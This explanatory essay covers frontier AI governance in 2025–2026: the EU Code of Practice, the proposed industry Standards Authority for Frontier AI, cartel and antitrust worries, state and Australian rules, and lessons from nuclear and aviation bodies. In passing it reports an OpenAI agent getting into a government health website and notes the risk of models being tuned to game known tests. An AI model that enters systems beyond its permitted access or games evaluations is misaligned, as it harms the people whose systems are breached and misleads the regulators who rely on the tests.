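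The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers and others. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

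### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA. The industry would mostly fund the body, and the government would oversee its work. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would set thresholds on a group of tests to decide which models counted as "frontier".

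At first, developers of those models would submit them voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, wherever it was made. Other models would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of several rival companies praised the idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred something closer to the FAA. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release.

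*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a report that within three days of Hassabis's essay, the White House was reviewing a similar plan developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

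The fullest account of the plan is probably 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article based on The Information's report. SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors. The companies hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself, partly because CAISI already does some of this work. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt CAISI has enough money and expertise to do the testing alone.

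Both accounts name possible leaders from outside the three companies, including former White House advisers from both parties. Respected leaders could make SAFA look more independent, but the companies would still pay for it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined.

One news aggregator said SAFA had formally launched in October, but other outlets don't appear to have confirmed this. As of early December 2026, it is safer to treat SAFA as a plan.

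### A safety body or a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. In November, Cohere itself signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, promising to help develop and follow common technical standards.

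Gomez's worry has a precedent in the boiler code. In 1971 an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant rules. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to ASME, and the chairman then wrote a reply suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The executive's company used the reply to discourage customers from buying the competitor's device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

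ASME's committees included people with different interests, but this didn't prevent the abuse. People with a financial interest in a ruling also have to stay out of it, and competitors need a way to appeal. If three competing companies set up and funded SAFA, it would need both protections even more than ASME did.

Small and open-source developers may at least avoid some of the costs. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Meta and many open-source developers reportedly wouldn't have to join SAFA's first round of assessments. But a developer exempt today could cross the threshold next year and find that its rivals have already written the rules. Exempting a powerful model because its weights are public would also make little sense for safety, since nobody can recall the copies.

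Meta objects to coordinating through a public or private body and says companies should take responsibility for their own products instead. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. Meta's approach avoids the risk of a cartel and lets companies try different methods. It works less well when companies share a supplier. Meta's tests used the faulty Irregular environment that also affected Anthropic and OpenAI, and other companies can't learn about such a flaw from one company's precautions.

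In September, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for an exemption just to discuss safety, while Amodei thought some safety conversations would need a narrow one. Several experts said existing law already allowed such talks, citing an official statement that companies may share cybersecurity information.

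Whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety probably depends on what they agree to do. An agreement to release fewer models reduces competition even if the motive is safety, while a common test for dangerous hacking abilities doesn't have to. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration objected. SAFA should have less need of an exemption if it limits itself to testing, reporting and audits.

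Sanctions would still be a problem. FINRA can punish a broker by expelling it because the law requires brokers to be members, but a company that left SAFA could go on selling its models. FINRA also has about 3,000 member firms, so losing one hardly affects its budget. If SAFA's three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost SAFA a third of its income.

According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. The US power industry has made this change. Power companies set up a voluntary council to improve reliability after a huge blackout in 1965. Another blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in 2003. Two years later, Congress passed a law that let a federal regulator make the industry's reliability rules compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Regulators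 could build on the voluntary rules, but it took nearly 40 years and a second major blackout to make them binding.

### What governments have done

The US government has preferred voluntary agreements. At the end of September, Trump and six AI firms, including Meta, signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Meta's signing was consistent with its objections to SAFA, because a company can improve its own controls without answering to an industry body.

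American states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law that protects whistleblowers and covers how companies report risks internally. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed national rules on audits, incident reports and testing before release, but none has become law.

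California's law carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. On its own, that wouldn't persuade a company to spend $20 million on a safety measure, even if it was sure to be caught. The state has other legal tools. In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. The suit cites the attack on Hugging Face.

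Illinois shows how public and private bodies could work together. The state can require an audit, but auditors need agreed methods and someone has to decide who is qualified. SAFA's planned accreditation scheme might provide both, much as ASME provides the code that states enforce. A developer might then satisfy several states with one audit instead of paying for a different one in each. The states would have to check that SAFA didn't make the audits too easy for the companies that fund it.

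Australia plans to make AI safety protections mandatory. On 10 November 2026, the government announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies operating there, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish a safety framework. The regulator could impose "significant penalties".

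The Australian plan is not yet law. The government has not published a draft, a start date or a threshold for which models the rules would cover. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes ministers as saying that the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise, so the country wouldn't need to build all of it from scratch.

Australia would also have to decide how to treat companies that report their own mistakes. A government review of the incident recommended exploring protections for people who report near misses and vulnerabilities, but Piper Alderman notes that the announcement doesn't limit how officials can use what companies disclose. A company that fears prosecution may report only what it can't hide. In aviation, pilots report mistakes to NASA partly because the FAA normally can't use the reports against them.

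International rules are at an earlier stage. As of November, ten companies and six governments, including Canada and France, had backed the Paris call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce it. Kahn suggests that a strong American standards body could in practice set rules for other countries, because many drug regulators already rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But such rules wouldn't cover a model that a government built only for its own military.

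### Does AI have what made INPO and CAST work?

Simpson and colleagues think voluntary bodies can use AI companies' expertise well without overburdening them. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and make five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. How far the lessons apply to AI depends on whether it has the conditions that helped the aviation and nuclear bodies, including a shared reputation, insurance, a strong regulator and members with similar operations.

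Companies that share a reputation have a reason to care about each other's safety. AI developers share one only partly. Customers can move from a developer that has had an accident to one that hasn't, and Anthropic went public very successfully in the same month that California sued OpenAI. But governments may respond to one company's failure by regulating all of them. Australia's plan, for example, followed an OpenAI incident and would apply to every frontier developer.

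Insurance gives American nuclear operators a financial stake in one another's safety, because every reactor owner may have to help pay for a major accident. Reddy adds that operators must buy as much private insurance as they can get, which led insurers to form a pool that has good reason to monitor the plants. AI has no similar scheme. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers act as private regulators because fewer losses let them charge less, win more customers and keep more of the premiums.

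Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear scheme to AI. Developers would be liable for catastrophes even if nobody could prove negligence, but only up to a limit, and they would have to carry insurance. Without insurance, a developer could go bankrupt before paying for the harm and would have too little reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance could also counter what economists call the winner's curse, in which the company that most underestimates a risk is the most willing to take it.

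Enforcing AI safety practice through insurance is promising, but insurers would have to price disasters that have never happened, for models that developers may replace before the policy expires. They could still charge less to a company that tests its network controls or lets auditors in.

INPO is backed by a federal regulator, the NRC, but an American AI body would have no equivalent. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for tighter rules on 30 November, pointing to their own recent pauses in testing and releasing models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). The pauses show that a company will sometimes hold back voluntarily, but not that its rivals will do the same. State governments and the European Commission can put some pressure on developers, but no American agency can shut down an unsafe model as readily as the NRC can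 shut down a reactor.

AI developers train similar kinds of model and often use the same testing software, so an inspector could apply much of what they learned at one company to another. But AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did when they founded INPO. Most utilities then had a local monopoly and didn't lose customers by lending an engineer to inspect a distant plant. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson called competition between AI developers "pretty ferocious". Few developers would want a rival's engineer looking at an unreleased model.

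An AI body would therefore need mostly permanent or independent inspectors, who wouldn't take what they learned back to a competitor. It would lose some of INPO's advantage, because INPO's visiting operators learn from the plants they inspect. It could partly make up for this by publishing general lessons without naming the company, as INPO does on its private website.

A body that sets AI safety requirements would also have to consider the cost to smaller firms. RAND studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, and warned that overly strict requirements could keep small companies out of the market. The body can reduce this risk by basing its requirements on what a model can do, so that a small company with a less capable model has few to meet.

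### Keeping the rules up to date

Hassabis would update his proposed body's tests about every three months. On METR's more recent estimates, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every four months. After t months, it has therefore grown by a factor of:

2^(t/4)

The table shows how far models would advance between revisions if that trend continued.

| Time between revisions | Example | Growth in task length |
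|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Hassabis's proposal | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | Annual review | 8 times |
| 2 years | ASME boiler code | 64 times |
| 5 years | ISO standards | About 33,000 times |

The trend may not last five years, but even an annual review could leave a test badly out of date. Lawmakers could write lasting duties, such as incident reporting and independent evaluation, into law and let a technical body maintain the tests. Australia's plan leaves room for this because it would require companies to respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

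The body also has to keep updating its definition of a frontier model. A company might prefer its model to score just below the threshold if the frontier label brings a 30-day wait before release, although Hassabis thinks developers will value the label's prestige. Secret tests would make it harder to aim for such a score, and Hassabis wants the body to develop its own tests, partly to stop developers from training their models to do well on known ones.

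OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure that doesn't need a new set of tasks every few months. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They would not cross those limits until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N fragments of text that actually come next, its perplexity is:

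e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that gives each correct fragment a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Raising the probability to 1 in 2 lowers the perplexity to 2, so a lower score is better.

Perplexity is easy to measure, but developers can compare scores fairly only if they use the same text and divide it into fragments the same way. Later training or better tools can also make a model more dangerous without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki would use other measurements too, and a standards body would need them to decide whether a model was safe to release.

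Quick revisions are risky if developers help write the tests, because they may be tempted to relax one that their next model is about to fail. The body that sets the tests could guard against this by letting its staff tighten a test immediately but requiring an independent vote and published reasons to loosen it. It could also give each test an expiry date, so that developers can't keep citing an old result just because nobody has replaced the test.
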